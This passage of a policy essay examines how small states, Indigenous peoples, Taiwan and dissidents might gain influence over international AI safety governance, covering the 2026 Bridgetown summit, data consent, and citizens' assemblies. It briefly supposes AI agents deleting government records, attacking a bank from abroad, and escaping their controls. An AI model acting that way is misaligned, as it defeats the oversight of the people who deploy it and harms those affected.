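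A common position can also hide disagreement. Argentina, Barbados, India, Nigeria and Pakistan all belong to the Group of 77, and in September 2026 their leaders took very different views on regulating and slowing frontier AI. A bloc that needs all of them to agree will tend to ask for what none of them opposes, such as money, training and access to technology. It would probably drop a demand for strict limits on frontier models before presenting its position, and other delegations might conclude that no developing country wanted such limits.

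### Conditions on market access

A government can pressure a company directly by deciding whether it may sell in its territory. The European Union does this on a large scale with its AI Act. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit in November 2026, President Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call to get access to markets, according to allAfrica (2026).

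Some weaker states have already used this power. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. Within days, xAI restricted the editing of such pictures. Both governments restored access by early February, after xAI promised further safeguards. British, European and Californian authorities were also investigating Grok, so the blocks were not the only pressure on the company. Even so, Indonesia probably achieved more by blocking Grok for three weeks than by signing statements at the Bletchley and Seoul AI summits.

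Nigeria's consumer protection agency fined Meta $220 million in 2024 over its treatment of Nigerians' data, and a tribunal upheld the fine the next year. Meta warned in court papers that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from the country, but it did not do so at the time. Nigeria has more than 200 million people, so a company that left would give up many future customers.

Small countries have much less to withhold. Barbados has about 280,000 people. If every one of them paid $20 a month for a chatbot, the company would receive about $67 million a year, which is 0.3% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in annual sales. The whole Caribbean Community (CARICOM), the regional bloc, has fewer than 20 million people, and most of them live in Haiti, where few could afford a subscription.

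Even rich countries can face US pressure when they put conditions on American technology companies. In June 2025, Canada dropped a tax on large digital companies the day before the first payments were due, because President Trump had broken off trade talks over it. A Caribbean government that depends on American tourists would have at least as much reason to worry about such pressure.

A small state can still ask a developer for things that take little extra work. A developer that already reports serious incidents to the European Union could easily send the same reports to Barbados, and would find it hard to justify refusing. Small states can also buy together. Several of Barbados's smaller neighbours have bought medicines jointly since 1986 and pay considerably less than they would separately. They could buy medical AI the same way and require tests in Caribbean Creole languages, although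 they would first have to agree on which system to buy.

### Critical minerals

Two African governments connected AI to their minerals at the UN in September 2026. Jahangir and Hendrix report that Prime Minister Judith Suminwa Tuluka of the Democratic Republic of Congo named cobalt among the minerals that AI infrastructure depends on. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, linked Africa's minerals to the continent's claim to a stake in making the rules. He also called for more "beneficiation", or processing ore at home instead of exporting it raw.

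DR Congo mines about three-quarters of the world's cobalt and has shown that it can move the market. It stopped exports in February 2025 and replaced the ban with quotas that October. The cobalt price more than doubled over the year. In December the government signed a partnership that gave American companies preferential access to its minerals, alongside a US-brokered peace agreement with Rwanda, though fighting in the east continued. The government used its minerals mainly to get help with a war, which most governments in its position would probably put ahead of AI.

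Cobalt is also a poor tool for influencing AI companies. Most of it goes into batteries, and chips contain very little. Chinese companies own many of the largest Congolese mines and refine most of the ore, so a cut in supply would hurt them before it affected AI companies in California. If the price stays high, battery makers can switch to designs without cobalt.

South Africa's position is a little stronger. It supplies most of the world's platinum and ruthenium, and manufacturers use thin layers of both in the hard disks that store much of the data in data centres. But processing more ore at home would bring South Africa jobs and income rather than a say in how companies test their models. Few governments, if any, appear to have traded minerals for influence over AI safety.

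China has had unusual success in using minerals as leverage. Its limits on rare-earth exports in 2025 helped persuade the United States to ease some trade restrictions, because China refines most of the world's rare earths and buyers could not quickly find another supplier. African states could get closer to that position if several of them processed their minerals and set export terms together, but this would take years and a great deal of electricity.

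### Sites and electricity for data centres

A country with cheap electricity, open land and quick permits can offer companies a place to run their models. The United Arab Emirates, which is rich but builds no model at the very frontier, has done this most successfully. In May 2025 it agreed with the United States on a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and six months later Washington approved the export of tens of thousands of advanced chips to the Emirati company G42. The Emirates gained computing power, but the United States kept control over who could receive the chips.

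Chileans won a smaller concession, but one closer to a safety condition. Residents of Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, campaigned for years against a Google data centre that would have used large amounts of water during a drought. In 2024 an environmental court partly reversed the permit, and Google said it would start again with an air-cooled design. The residents changed the centre's design, but not what Google would do with the models running there.

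The timing of such demands matters. In the 1970s Raymond Vernon described the "obsolescing bargain", in which a foreign company starts with the upper hand but loses much of its bargaining power once it has invested, because it cannot move a mine or an oil well. The pattern applies only partly to data centres, since chips are a large part of the cost and the owner can ship them elsewhere. A government that wants something in return for a site, such as free computing time for local safety researchers, should therefore secure it in the first contract.

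### Why Barbados hosted a summit

Barbados has few minerals, a tiny market and little spare electricity, but other leaders listen to its prime minister, Mia Mottley. She became known for the Bridgetown Initiative, a plan to make international lenders treat vulnerable countries better. A speech on her office's website described it as "changing the rules of the game" (Barbados Prime Minister's Office, 2024). The plan has had some practical results. In 2023, for example, the World Bank began to let small states pause debt repayments after a disaster.

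Barbados was a natural choice for a UN leader who wanted a small state's concerns to get attention. It also chaired the Climate Vulnerable Forum, a group of 77 countries (not the Group of 77), and was due to host the UN Scientific Panel's second in-person meeting that November. Dunya News reported that Guterres had compared AI governance with climate change, saying that developing countries should have an equal voice in both. He was leaving office at the end of December, so he had little time to start anything.

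Guterres and Mottley co-hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November 2026. At the start of the summit, Guterres expressed disappointment that climate negotiations in Türkiye had ended the day before without an overarching agreement, according to allAfrica (2026).

The UN had expected about 150 participants, some of them online. More than 250 took part, from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026), a Chinese report by the news agency Xinhua. Global Issues had listed ministers from Finland and Norway, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts among those due to attend. The organisers left military uses of AI off the agenda.

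Mottley argued that a country unable to understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people, so safety and inclusion belong together. Her most specific demand was that buyers be able to cut off a model.

A government can sensibly demand the right to order a shutdown of the AI systems it buys. If a tax office's AI agent starts deleting records, officials should not have to wait for a support line abroad to open. The contract would need to name who can give the order, how quickly the company must obey, and how the office would keep working without the model. Working without the model is the hardest part, because a government that runs its hospitals on one model may not dare to switch it off.

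The switch would be much less useful against an agent that attacks a Barbadian bank from servers abroad. Barbados would not be that agent's customer, so it would have no contract to enforce. It could cut off its own access to the company's models while the attack continued. To stop the attack, it would need the company or the company's government to act, which would require an international agreement or a law in the company's home country.

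### What the summit called for and what it settled

Guterres asked UN member states to develop "within the next year" a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Grenada Chronicle's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026). He listed six parts:

- shared safety measures
- common approaches to testing
- clear safeguards and standards
- basic requirements for transparency
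- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- support so that every country can put these into practice

At the close of the summit, he made a more modest request, calling on states to "begin discussions". His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had already said that countries could use the framework to build their own safety systems, and that it would not be a treaty or regulation.

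Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also wanted governments, businesses and philanthropies to set up regional pools of GPUs, the chips that run AI models, so that every country would have a basic amount of computing power. Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, thought the summit had heeded the Finnish and Norwegian call on frontier models.

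The summit's only collective result was the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South.

| Proposal | Who made it | Position at the end of the summit |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management framework within a year | Guterres | A request to member states, with no negotiated text |
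| Buyer's power to cut off a model | Mottley | A demand that no company is known to have accepted |
| Shared regional GPU pools | Participants | A proposal with no announced site or budget |
| Initiative to keep frontier models under human control | Participants | An appeal for support |
| Accepting the Paris Call as a condition of market access | Macron | An argument in a video message |
| More investment in the Global South | The Call to Action | Issued, but voluntary |

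Barbados therefore gained attention and a chance to choose the topics for discussion, but it did not secure any new obligations on companies or powerful states. Binding rules were unlikely from the start because the United States preferred a voluntary code that American technology executives had accepted at the White House in September.

The regional pools are probably the easiest of these proposals to carry out. Renting 64 high-end GPUs for a year at $3 an hour each would cost about $1.7 million, or roughly $112,000 for each of CARICOM's fifteen full members. Eight teams could test large open models at the same time. The members would have to decide whose tests came first and pay people to run them.

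Caribbean ministers endorsed a regional AI policy roadmap on 18 June 2026, according to CPA UK (2026), which supports Commonwealth parliaments. Heads of government also agreed to set up a commission to advise on a regional approach to AI. These agreements attracted far less attention than the summit, but a joint position in talks with a company would have to start with steps like these.

It is hard for a bloc to settle how much freedom each member gives up. In The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026), the Bahamian minister Sebastian Bastian calls for Caribbean countries to pool expertise and resources while keeping national control over critical decisions. This is understandable, but a company could then offer one country cheap computing in return for signing early, and the others would lose much of their bargaining power. In the invented example, the company's walk-away value would start to rise from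 30 back towards 60. A bloc can reduce this danger by agreeing that no member will sign before a set date, or that any discount goes to all members.

### Small island states in climate talks

Small island states have tried to influence powerful countries before. They formed the Alliance of Small Island States in 1990, when the UN was preparing negotiations on a climate treaty. It now has 39 members. Most also belong to the Group of 77, but that group includes Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters, which had little interest in cutting oil use.

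In 1994 Trinidad and Tobago submitted the alliance's draft protocol, which would have required rich countries to cut emissions by 20% from 1990 levels by 2005. This was the first draft text for what became the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. The final protocol's cuts averaged only about 5%, with a later deadline, so the islands influenced the form of the agreement much more than its strength.

Their best-known success came in Paris in 2015, when governments agreed to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5 °C. The islands had campaigned for that limit for years, while most large countries preferred 2 °C. Scientists, courts and investors now use it as a standard measure. Even so, average warming for 2024 exceeded 1.5 °C.

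The political scientist Carola Betzold argued in 2010 that the alliance had "borrowed" power during the early talks, because its members had so little of their own. The islands used scientific findings and their moral position as countries that had done almost nothing to cause the problem. They also borrowed expertise from lawyers at a London organisation, now called the Foundation for International Environmental Law and Development, who advised them and helped draft proposals. A group of small states in AI talks could use a university's computer scientists in the same way, as long as the states gave the instructions.

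Research on delegations shows why borrowing was necessary. Heike Schroeder, Maxwell Boykoff and Laura Spiers examined national delegations at UN climate conferences from 1995 to 2009. Large emerging economies such as Brazil and China had greatly increased the size of their delegations, while many African and small island states had kept theirs small or reduced them. The researchers concluded that such differences limit the poorest countries' negotiating power. As in Geneva, a small delegation misses most of the parallel meetings.

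Delegation size is good evidence of who can follow the talks but weaker evidence of who influences them, because countries that care more about a subject send more people, and powerful countries would have influence even with small teams. The islands achieved some of their best results with few delegates by dividing the meetings among themselves. If ten islands could each send one more person, they would probably achieve more by covering ten different sessions than by all attending the same one.

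Coordination also takes time. At the 2023 climate conference in Dubai, the alliance's members were still outside the room, agreeing on their position, when the conference president declared the main decision adopted. Anne Rasmussen of Samoa, the alliance's lead negotiator, then told the conference that the islands had not been in the room. Delegates gave her a standing ovation but did not change the text.

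Members of a coalition can disagree even when they face the same threat. Rising seas could submerge both Tuvalu and the Maldives, but at the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference Tuvalu rejected the accord large countries had put together, while the president of the Maldives urged others to accept it. The threat from AI is less uniform, since one island may fear losing call-centre jobs while another mainly wants a medical model that works.

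Small states also have less procedural power in AI talks than in climate talks. Climate conferences normally adopt decisions by consensus, so islands can delay a decision by objecting, which they could not do at Bridgetown or the UN Global Dialogue. If governments take up Guterres's request, a consensus rule would let states like Barbados hold out for computing power or incident reports, but it would also let the United States and China block an agreement. A coalition of willing states could write the framework much sooner, but small states would have to win their terms before they joined.

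## Indigenous peoples, unrecognised states and people under repressive governments

Barbados can hold out for better terms before joining a coalition of states on AI because the member states have to ask it to join. No coalition has to ask the Sámi or Taiwan, and nobody can safely ask a dissident in Riyadh. Inviting more states would not change this, because the UN and most AI summits work with one delegation per state, which the government chooses and which speaks for everyone in the territory. An Indigenous people therefore depends on a government that it may be fighting in court over land. A government that other states do not recognise gets no delegation, while a repressive government can send one and say that its people are content.

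### How Indigenous peoples choose who speaks

In July 2026, a week after the Global Dialogue, the UN's seven-member expert body on Indigenous rights held a panel on AI in Geneva. The United Nations has an automatic transcript, which shows how varied the speakers' mandates were:

- Maren Storslett sits on the executive council of the Sámi Parliament in Norway, which Sámi voters elect.
- Anne Dennis is a councillor of the New South Wales Aboriginal Land Council in Australia, whose members vote for its councillors.
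- A speaker from the Ryukyu Islands of Japan read out a joint statement on behalf of delegates from many peoples, Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus' *EMRIP19* (2026).

A parliament gives a people's representative the clearest mandate, but few peoples have one. Others decide through elders or village assemblies, many of which have never sent anyone to international meetings in Geneva. A caucus can agree on a text within days, but villagers in Nagaland, for example, cannot vote out the person who reads it aloud.

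An organiser who sends out an agenda two months before a summit cannot expect an answer from a people that consults its communities properly, because that takes far longer. Mexico's delegate, for example, told the panel that the government would put a draft law on Indigenous rights, including access to AI training, to 16,728 communities belonging to 69 Indigenous peoples and the Afro-Mexican people.

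Some peoples have to win recognition as Indigenous before they can argue about representation. A federation of Khmer Krom, from the Mekong Delta, told the panel that Vietnam denies their Indigenous status. It feared that AI models trained on official records would repeat the denial as fact. A member of India's parliament took the floor to reject the Indian government's position that the country has no distinct Indigenous peoples.

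### Standing and travel money at the UN

Docip's *UNPFII InfoGuide 2025* (2025) describes the UN's three bodies for Indigenous peoples: the Permanent Forum, the Expert Mechanism that held the AI panel, and a Special Rapporteur. The Permanent Forum has sixteen members. Governments nominate eight, and the president of the UN's Economic and Social Council appoints the others after consulting Indigenous organisations. More than 1,000 people came to the Forum's 2026 session. The Forum can advise UN agencies and governments but cannot oblige them to do anything.

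At other UN meetings, Indigenous organisations usually have to register as non-governmental organisations. The first gained consultative status in 1977, according to the International Indian Treaty Council's *IITC Highlights Important Recommendations in the Draft Final Report* (2026). An elected Indigenous parliament fits poorly into the non-governmental category because it is a public authority, not a pressure group. The General Assembly promised in 2017 to keep working on a better arrangement. Eight years later, the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues' *Draft report* (2025) still asked states to complete that work.

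The UN Voluntary Fund for Indigenous Peoples, set up in 1985, pays for some people to attend. At least two speakers on the AI panel had grants from it, one from the Veps people of north-western Russia and one Māori. A different fund, the Trust Fund, supports the Permanent Forum's own work. Grist reports that yearly contributions to the Trust Fund fell from more than $300,000 in 2021 to less than $50,000 in 2026, and that only three states still pay into it.

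### Free, prior and informed consent

The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, refers repeatedly to free, prior and informed consent. "Free" means without pressure, "prior" means before the decision, and "informed" means with a full explanation in terms people understand. A people gives consent as a group, through its own institutions. Article 19 calls on states to consult "in order to obtain" this consent before they adopt laws that may affect Indigenous peoples. Many Indigenous lawyers read the phrase as a right to refuse, while several governments read it as a duty to seek consent. The Declaration is not a treaty, so no court can settle its meaning for all states.

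Suppose a company wants 500 hours of elders' stories to train a speech model. It would first have to find out which body makes such decisions for that people. It would then have to explain what the model will do, who will be able to use it and what the people will get, wait as long as the customary procedure takes, and accept any refusal. The Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus objects to companies treating a ticked box as consent. It argues that the knowledge belongs to the people collectively, so no single user can sign it away.

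The procedure works badly for material that companies have already taken from the web. It is too late for prior consent, and a developer cannot easily remove one people's stories from a trained model without retraining it. Another delegate at the July panel raised the newer worry that someone could use AI to fabricate the record of a consultation.

### The CARE principles

In September 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous data experts, published four principles for data about Indigenous peoples. They complement an older set, FAIR, whose purpose is to make research data easy to find and reuse. Their initials spell CARE:

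- Collective benefit: the people as a whole should gain from the use of the data.
- Authority to control: the people's own institutions decide who may use the data and for what.
- Responsibility: users must show how their work supports the people, and help it build its own skills.
- Ethics: the people's own values count in judging harm, from collection to reuse.

In *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025), the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples says governments and companies should apply these principles. As an example of what can happen otherwise, it cites Adivasi communities in India, who lost land because the country's digitised land records had no way to record collective ownership. The Saami Council adopted its own version of the principles in 2024.

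Nobody has made them binding on AI developers. Noelani Arista, a historian of Hawaii at McGill University, told the July panel that people often speak of "data sovereignty" but hardly agree on what it means. The study's definition of Indigenous data includes any data that "may affect" Indigenous peoples. Read literally, that covers weather records and most of what a frontier model learns from. A developer could more realistically start with recordings, sacred material and health data.

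The UN Scientific Panel found that models' safeguards are weaker in some languages with little digital text, and testers need material in those languages to find the gaps. A people that withholds material in its language from companies protects itself from exploitation but may leave the model more dangerous for its own members. It could reduce this conflict by writing the test questions itself and keeping them private. Testers would benefit too, because a company cannot train its model to pass questions it has never seen.

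### Te Hiku Media's terms for its language

Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, is probably the best-known example of an Indigenous organisation setting terms for AI built on its language. According to RNZ, New Zealand's public radio, it started in 1990 and belongs to five iwi, or Māori tribes. By the time speech recognition became practical, it had decades of recordings of people speaking te reo Māori, many of them elders.

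Te Hiku digitised more than 30 years of this material, about 1,000 hours. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that Te Hiku trains its models only on material that people contributed with full consent, and that contributors keep ownership. In 2019 Te Hiku won a seven-year government grant, starting in 2020, for a language technology project called Papa Reo. It was the only successful applicant outside a university. Its tools now include speech recognition and an app for practising pronunciation.

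The terms are in a "kaitiakitanga" licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship. Anyone who uses the tools must agree not to use them for surveillance or discrimination, among other things. ITU reports that the licence covers all of Te Hiku's partnerships with outside organisations. A more detailed agreement with RNZ bars any rebroadcast or reuse of the recordings beyond what the two sides have agreed, and provides for a review of how well the tools handle dialects and old names.

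Te Hiku could insist on these terms because it owned the archive, employed its own engineers and had public money, so it did not need a technology company's help. Few peoples have all of these. The licence also binds only those who accept it. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model whose training data included Māori speech from the web. Te Hiku's staff objected publicly but had no contract to enforce. The five iwi control only their own recordings, and people all over New Zealand speak Māori and post it online.

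### What Indigenous bodies have asked for

The requests became more specific over about fourteen months:

- In May 2025, UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues asked UN agencies that work on AI to include Indigenous peoples in their processes, and offered to help find experts.
- The same year, UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples advised governments and companies to seek consent, invest in Indigenous-led AI and hold AI producers to account for taking intellectual property.
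- In spring 2026, the Permanent Forum called for a section on Indigenous peoples in every framework for developing or deploying AI.
- In July 2026, Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus asked for specific UN guidance on AI, and for money for technology that communities control directly.

Other speakers in July wanted a standing working group, a global plan of action with a complaints procedure, or Indigenous councils with a veto over government AI contracts.

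Data centres came up repeatedly. Many people quoted in Mongabay's *Indigenous advocates push for rights protections around AI data centers* (2026) worried about land, water and food, though some saw opportunities if companies obtained consent first. A speaker from the International Indian Treaty Council said at the panel that an AI data centre that Meta and the government of Alberta plan near Edmonton would use more than 7 billion litres of water a year, and that the affected treaty nations had not consented. The organisation asked the UN experts to support peoples who want a moratorium on new centres until the dangers to health and land are addressed.

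Land may be Indigenous peoples' strongest bargaining tool in AI. Companies need sites for data centres, and an Indigenous nation with a legal right to refuse one could ask for more than jobs or cleaner cooling. For example, it could ask for its own testers to have access to the company's models. There is no well-known case of a nation bargaining in this way.

There is little record of Indigenous peoples taking part in frontier AI safety work. Indigenous organisations have concentrated on data, language, surveillance and land, and it is hard to find one that has tested a frontier model for dangerous abilities or has a seat at a safety institute. Australia's delegate told the July panel that Indigenous peoples must be decision-makers in AI and that Australia would set up an AI safety institute, but mentioned no First Nations role in the institute. Asking for a seat there would be more useful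 than making another general recommendation. Grist quotes a report on the Permanent Forum which concluded that the number of recommendations had grown without any matching means of following them up.

### Taiwan

Taiwan has an elected government, about 23 million people and the factories that make almost every leading AI chip, but only about a dozen states recognise it. Its government lost China's UN seat to Beijing in 1971, and China treats any official role for Taiwan as a challenge to its claim to the island.

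| Forum | Taiwan's footing |
|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | No delegation, because only member states send one |
| Bletchley declaration | Not a signatory |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Not a founding member |
| APEC and the World Trade Organization | Full member under another name, but neither body tests frontier models |
| Expert meetings and exchanges | Individuals and agencies take part by invitation |

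The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) lists ten founding members, and Taiwan is not one of them. No intergovernmental body devoted to AI safety appears to have admitted Taiwan since. Individuals can take part more freely. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk in 2023, and signing did not require any government's approval.

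Taiwan could contribute to a testing network. Its AI Evaluation Center has assessed 163 language models on how well they handle traditional Chinese, understand Taiwanese society and fit Taiwan's values, according to Taiwan News. These tests concern deployment risk and would not show whether a model can help someone attack a power grid. The centre plans to exchange methods with foreign organisations through seminars and expert visits, according to a speech on SayIt, a public archive of transcripts. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *International AI Expert Exchange* lists a symposium in October 2025 with a researcher from a South Korean institute. Such meetings share knowledge, but they give Taiwan no vote on a common test and no assurance that other countries will accept its results.

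According to an opinion article in Taipei Times (2026), if large markets adopt UN risk categories, Taiwanese software firms will have to comply with them without having helped to write them, and firms that cannot comply may lose their place in supply chains.

Taiwan has great control over chips but cannot get into AI safety talks. It has tried using chips for diplomatic ends. In September 2025 it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's office there, and suspended them within days when South Africa offered talks. But Taiwan has the most leverage over states that matter little to frontier AI. Threatening to withhold chips from the United States would endanger the country Taiwan relies on for its defence.

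Taiwan's absence is still a practical problem for safety. Any agreement to limit very large training runs would need a count of existing chips, and TSMC's records would be among the best evidence. Somaliland, which also holds its own elections and has very little recognition, has no comparable asset and seems to play almost no part in AI safety debates.

### A conference that had to choose whom to exclude

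RightsCon, a large yearly conference on human rights and technology, met in Taipei in 2025. Its organiser, the rights group Access Now, chose Lusaka, Zambia, for the next one, in May 2026. Digital Rights Watch's *State interference and censorship at RightsCon 2026* (2026) explains that the aim was to spare African delegates the visa problems they had faced elsewhere.

On 29 April, six days before the conference was due to open, Zambia's government postponed it, saying it needed fuller disclosure of the topics. A minister had earlier mentioned security clearances for some speakers. Human Rights Watch's *Zambia summit on human rights technology effectively canceled* (2026) calls these reasons flimsy. Access Now said it had been told that the conference could go ahead only if it toned down certain topics and excluded Taiwanese participants, even online. It refused, and the conference did not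 take place.

Freedom House's *TNR Watch* (2026), a bulletin on governments that silence critics abroad, attributes the cancellation of RightsCon to Chinese pressure. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *What the RightsCon Cancellation Means for Digital Rights* more cautiously describes circumstantial evidence, including Chinese funding for the conference centre and a grant to Zambia announced three days earlier. Access Now's account of the conditions is stronger evidence than the timing of the grant.

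Digital Rights Watch concludes that the conference cannot reliably meet in countries where China has a lot of leverage. That would rule out much of Africa, and if the conference met in Europe, some participants would again be refused visas. An organiser of AI safety talks could hold linked meetings in two countries, but the Lusaka demand also covered taking part by video, so a second venue would help only people who could travel to it.

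### People who cannot speak safely

A government that uses AI to watch its critics is unlikely to send a delegate who will criticise the practice. Independent speakers can criticise it, but they may be punished when they go home. In December 2025, Russian police arrested Daria Egereva, an Indigenous Selkup campaigner active in UN climate talks. Cultural Survival, an Indigenous rights group, took part in an event on her case at the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues the next spring, and describes a growing pattern of retaliation against people who speak at the UN.

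The threat also affects what listeners can learn from those who do speak. At the July panel, a legal scholar from a Russian state university praised the government's work on Indigenous languages. The scholar may well have meant it, but nobody in the room could tell whether it would have been safe to criticise that work.

Organisers of AI safety meetings have published almost nothing on how they protect people at risk, so most of what is known about this comes from human rights work.

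Exiles can criticise a government in public. The Khmer Krom federation, which is run from abroad, told the July panel about two arrests in Vietnam that year. But exiles' knowledge goes out of date. Someone who left in 2015 may know a lot about the secret police but very little about a welfare algorithm introduced in 2024. Exiles may also belong to one faction, and police can still question their relatives.

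Anonymous testimony lets people speak without leaving their country. An intermediary such as a university checks who the witness is, removes details that could identify them and compares the account with other evidence. But if only four engineers worked on a surveillance system, almost any useful detail will point to one of them. The audience also has to trust the intermediary, especially now that anyone can generate a convincing false witness with AI.

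At a closed meeting, participants can use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. This works among people who trust one another, but it fails if one guest reports to an embassy. It also leaves no public record that a campaigner could later use to hold a company to what it said.

Regional bodies can raise a problem without naming the person who reported it, and some have courts or commissions that accept complaints from individuals. But they are least able to help people under repressive governments, because those governments are members and can leave or put pressure on them. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger left the West African bloc ECOWAS in January 2025, and their citizens can no longer count on its court. In 2018, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights withdrew a lesbian group's observer status under pressure from African governments.

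International rights groups can also speak in place of vulnerable communities. Access Now did this in its *Oral Statement* (2026) at the Global Dialogue, where its analyst introduced the group as a defender of people and communities at risk. The group's staff could speak freely, but the communities had not elected them.

Researchers abroad can gather some evidence without involving anyone who lives under a repressive government. A researcher in Sweden, for example, can test whether a model answers questions about such a government honestly in the language of the country it rules, or whether the model will help someone identify a protester from a photograph. These tests can't show what people in that country want, but they don't put them in danger.

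### Whether hearing them costs cooperation on safety

China builds frontier AI and would probably leave a forum that seated Taiwan as a state. Losing China would be much worse for an agreement to limit frontier models than leaving out Taiwan, so negotiators who exclude Taiwan for this reason are making a defensible choice.

Unrecognised states can take part in some international bodies without a state's seat. China and Taiwan have both sat in APEC since 1991, with Taiwan under the name "Chinese Taipei". A network of testing laboratories could admit laboratories instead of countries. Taiwan's access to such arrangements depends on Beijing's attitude at the time. It attended the World Health Assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, then stopped receiving invitations after its voters elected a president whom Beijing distrusted.

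Governments have tolerated Indigenous speakers better. Russia's delegate addressed the July panel along with Indigenous delegates from several countries, some of whom accused their governments of serious abuses. States probably accept this because the panel decides nothing. If Indigenous peoples gained a vote on binding rules, some governments would resist much harder, so their tolerance in Geneva does not prove the objection wrong.

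Safety is one reason to hear dissidents. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new illness, and other countries lost time they could have used to prepare. An engineer in a country that punishes such warnings has reason to keep quiet after seeing an AI agent escape its controls. Foreign governments might then learn of the accident only when the agent reached their own networks.

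## Citizens' assemblies and surveys across borders

Surveys and citizens' assemblies offer a way to hear from people in a territory without letting one delegation speak for everyone. An engineer who dares not report an AI accident in public might still answer an anonymous questionnaire, and a lottery can pick a Sámi reindeer herder or a Taipei shopkeeper without any government's nomination. A survey mostly collects opinions that people already have. In a citizens' assembly, ordinary people chosen by lottery study a question, discuss it and make recommendations, so the result shows what they think after they have had time to consider it.

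### How a cross-border assembly works

The most developed model comes from climate politics. A first Global Assembly of 100 people met online around the 2021 climate conference in Glasgow. Tim Davies of Connected by Data, a British non-profit that wants communities to have more say over data and AI, describes a second assembly in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. It was linked to the 2025 conference in Brazil, and its 100 members spent more than 40 hours learning about climate and food.

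An assembly on AI could follow much the same steps:

1. Agree on a question, and find a decision-maker who will receive the answer.
2. Draw 100 points on a map of the world, so that a place's chance depends on how many people live there. The 2021 organisers used population data from NASA.
3. Ask a community organisation near each point to approach people in streets and homes and list several who are willing to take part.
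4. Hold a second lottery among these people, adjusted so that the final hundred match the world's population in age, gender and education.
5. Pay the members, and lend a device and an internet connection to anyone who needs them.
6. Have experts with different views brief the members, after an outside committee has checked the material for balance.
7. Let members talk in small groups with a facilitator, then question the experts in full sessions.
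8. Draft recommendations, vote on them and deliver them to the decision-maker.

Local recruitment is particularly useful for politically weak countries and peoples, because a host in Lodwar can bring in someone who does not read and has never owned a computer. But the host also decides whom to approach, and people with small children or two jobs are more likely to refuse.

Translation takes up much of the meeting time. A hundred people might speak forty languages, and in 2021 the hosts interpreted for members who did not know English. If a host repeats every sentence, 40 hours of meetings leave about 20 hours for discussion. The host may also have to invent a phrase for "AI agent", and a poor choice could leave one member discussing a different subject from everyone else.

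### The arithmetic of the lottery

Barbados has about 280,000 of the world's 8.2 billion people. If organisers draw 100 seats by population, it can expect this many:

100 × 280,000 ÷ 8,200,000,000 = 0.0034 seats

Barbados has about 0.0034% of the world's population, so the chance that an assembly of 100 people drawn at random includes at least one Barbadian is 1 − (1 − 0.000034)^100, or about one in 300. If a new assembly were drawn every year, a Barbadian would take part about once in three centuries. India would get 18 seats on average. Taiwan would get 0.28, which gives it about one chance in four of having a member. The 39 small island developing states in the UN have around 65 million people and would together get 0.8 of a seat on average.

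Each Barbadian has the same chance of being chosen as anyone else, about one in 82 million, so the lottery is not unfair to them as individuals. Members do not represent their countries, and one Barbadian could not tell the others what Barbadians think. But an assembly without an islander lacks an islander's knowledge, and its members may never discuss how a tiny state could stop an AI agent that attacks from abroad.

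Organisers can change these odds by reserving seats, or by allocating seats to each country in proportion to the square root of its population, which favours small countries without giving every country the same number. In *The Global Representativeness Index*, Hadfield and Konya (2026) count every person equally by default when judging whether a sample represents the world, but offer square-root weighting as an alternative.

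| How organisers fill the seats | Expected seats for Barbados | Chance of any Barbadian | Expected seats for India | A Barbadian's chance compared with an Indian's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seats by population | 0.0034 | 1 in 300 | 18 | Equal |
| 100 seats, ten of them reserved for small island states | 0.04 | 1 in 24 | 16 | 14 times |
| 100 seats by square root of population | 0.06 | 1 in 16 | 4.5 | 72 times |
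| One seat for each of 193 UN member states | 1 | Certain | 1 | 5,200 times |

Ten reserved seats take fewer than two from India and almost guarantee that islanders participate, though probably not Barbadians. One seat per state guarantees a Barbadian, but it represents people as unequally as the General Assembly does and gives the Sámi nothing. They would need a reserved seat, and somebody would have to decide which peoples qualify. That would revive the dispute over recognition that a lottery was supposed to avoid.

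A separate regional lottery may suit small countries better. If the Caribbean Community drew 50 members by lot from its roughly 19 million people, Barbados would average 0.74 seats and have about an even chance of getting at least one. About 31 of the 50 members would be Haitian. If this assembly sent two members to a global assembly of 100, the region's share of seats would be nearly nine times its share of the world's population.

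Surveys can largely avoid this trade-off. A polling company can interview 1,000 people in a tiny country and 1,000 in India, report each result separately, and give the Indian answers more weight when it calculates a world average. An assembly cannot do this, because nobody can weight what members say in a conversation by the population of their country.

### Three exercises that reached the Global South

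The Collective Intelligence Project, an American non-profit, runs a repeated online survey called Global Dialogues. Participants spend 15 to 60 minutes answering questions, writing opinions in their own words and voting on what others have written, according to the project's *Global Dialogues*. The company Prolific recruits the participants and has the questions translated into seven languages.

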